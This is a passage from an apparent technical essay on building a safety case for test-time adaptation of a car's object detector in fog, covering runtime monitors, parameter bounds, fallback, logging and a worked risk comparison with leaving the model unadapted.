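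Supporters can answer that the monitor should use other sensors and that testers should measure how often the monitor and the model fail together. This answer is good for a tipped camera but less convincing for dense fog, which can also affect the lidar.

A dynamic safety case connects this argument to what happens on the road. Denney and Pai, whose work Paterson and colleagues summarise, developed such a framework for uncrewed vehicles that use neural networks to taxi autonomously. They derived recovery mechanisms and indicators to monitor during operation. For a car in fog, the claim "visibility is at least 150 metres" could depend on a visibility sensor. If visibility fell below that limit, the claim would fail and the car would no longer be permitted to continue at normal speed.

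Monitoring can also reveal hazards missing from the original list. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. Clinical use revealed that the system could correctly classify a sample as positive but mark too little of the tissue, so the team had to revise its hazard analysis.

A car can automatically withdraw permission when an assumption fails, but restoring it is harder to automate. Picardi and colleagues expect people to assess how a change affects the safety case, because this requires judgement and an understanding of why a given monitor exists. Their examples of monitors include a moisture sensor, used to lower the expected accuracy of a sign detector in fog, and a check that pedestrians don't suddenly vanish or jump to impossible places, but neither proves that new weights are safe.

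The manufacturer also needs to know how often the process ran. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) recommends reporting incidents and disengagements together with the distance covered and the driving environment. For TTA, these data would have to separate kilometres driven with active updates from those driven without. Otherwise nobody could calculate whether adaptation had raised or lowered the incident rate.

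### A safety case for an adapter in fog

Suppose an operator wants its cars to update an adapter in fog, and a camera may have moved since its last calibration. The top claim could be:

With the adapter active, the car is acceptably safe at up to 50 km/h in fog with at least 150 metres of visibility, even if a camera has moved.

| Sub-claim | What the manufacturer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Benefit over the source model | The adapted model detects more road users in real fog and places them at least as accurately |
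| No loss on rare classes | The adapted model loses at most 1% of the pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists that the source model finds |
| Bounded change | Each parameter stays within a fixed distance of its released value, and even the worst permitted model is acceptable |
| Detection in time | A monitor detects harmful updates and moved cameras early enough to avoid a collision |
| Safe fallback | After an alarm, the car can slow down and stop without relying on the adapted model |
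| Reproducible logs | Investigators can rerun a decision with the weights that produced it |

The case also needs an absolute test result for the whole car, because an adapted model can be better than the source model and still not be good enough.

There is some evidence of a benefit. In artificial fog, the adapters of Yoo and colleagues clearly improved an older detector, while FogTTA, which doesn't use an adapter, improved the much stronger RF-DETR by only 1.5 points. A manufacturer would probably start with a strong detector, so the smaller gain may be more realistic. Both results are for 2D detection, and neither test included a change in camera position. The manufacturer would need long recordings of real fog with 3D labels, some made with the camera in its correct position and some with it tilted.

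For rare classes, testers could run both models on the same encounters. If the source model finds 300 cyclists and the adapted model also finds all of them, the upper bound on the share of cyclists lost is 1%. Repeating this for three classes at three distance ranges requires 2,700 encounters. A cyclist whom the adapted model places ten metres too far away should count as lost. Published class scores don't measure this loss, because an average can rise even when the adapted model misses some cyclists that the source model found.

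A fixed limit on the parameters is easy to program, although P²-TTA's limit moves with its recent weights. It is harder to show that every model within the limit is acceptable. The driving experiments tested the models that adaptation produced, not the worst ones that a limit would allow. Fang and colleagues stress that keeping parameters stable and improving planned paths are different goals that need separate evaluation, so evidence of stability can't replace evidence of better paths.

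The weakest part of the case is showing that a harmful update would be detected in time. Suppose the car could first detect a pedestrian at 100 metres. At 50 km/h it needs 14 metres to brake, which leaves about six seconds to detect the harmful update and start braking. Slowing to 30 km/h would extend this to about 11 seconds, but the alarm of Schirmer and colleagues could take up to 80 seconds.

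The monitor also needs a separate check of the camera's position, such as a comparison with the vehicle's motion or with a lidar. If the check fails, the car should stop updating and discard the adapter's changes, since it may be unable to determine how many it made after the camera moved. Fog can make this check less reliable by hiding the distant objects it uses.

Restoring the source model is only part of a safe fallback. It removes what the adapter has learned but doesn't correct a tilted camera, so the source model will also put pedestrians in the wrong places. The car also needs distances from another sensor, a lower speed and somewhere to stop. Stopping this way requires no new technology, but the manufacturer would have to test it with fog, a tilted camera and a sudden reset together.

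Reproducible logs are the easiest part to provide, since the weights of a lightweight update take up little storage. Investigators also need the frames and the information that the model carried forward from earlier ones. Thirty seconds of uncompressed video from six 1,600 × 900-pixel cameras at ten frames per second takes up 7.8 gigabytes, so a car would probably save video only around incidents. It should save the weights as well as the data needed to recalculate them, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, and the resulting rounding differences could grow over many updates.

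### The risk of leaving the model unchanged

Leaving a model unadapted also has risks. Picardi and colleagues point out that a change in the environment can invalidate the safety case of a model that hasn't changed. If a source model's fog tests covered only light fog, there is no valid evidence that it is safe in dense fog.

Suppose the source model misses 4 out of 1,000 pedestrians in fog. Adaptation reduces this to 3 on most drives, but on 1 drive in 1,000 it goes wrong and the model misses 100 out of 1,000. The average is then

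0.999 × 3 + 0.001 × 100 ≈ 3.1

Adaptation would still prevent more missed pedestrians than it caused. That would change only if it went wrong on more than about 1% of drives. An authority that considered only the harmful updates could therefore choose the option that misses more pedestrians.

The rates in this example are invented, and the comparison assumes the car drives in fog either way. If 3.1 misses per 1,000 are too many, the car should stay out of fog whether or not it adapts. The argument for adapting is stronger when fog forms while the car is on a motorway and it has to continue for several minutes before it can stop safely. But TTA may need much of that time to have any effect, whereas driving more slowly reduces the risk at once. An adapter trained and tested for fog before the winter would also be available immediately.
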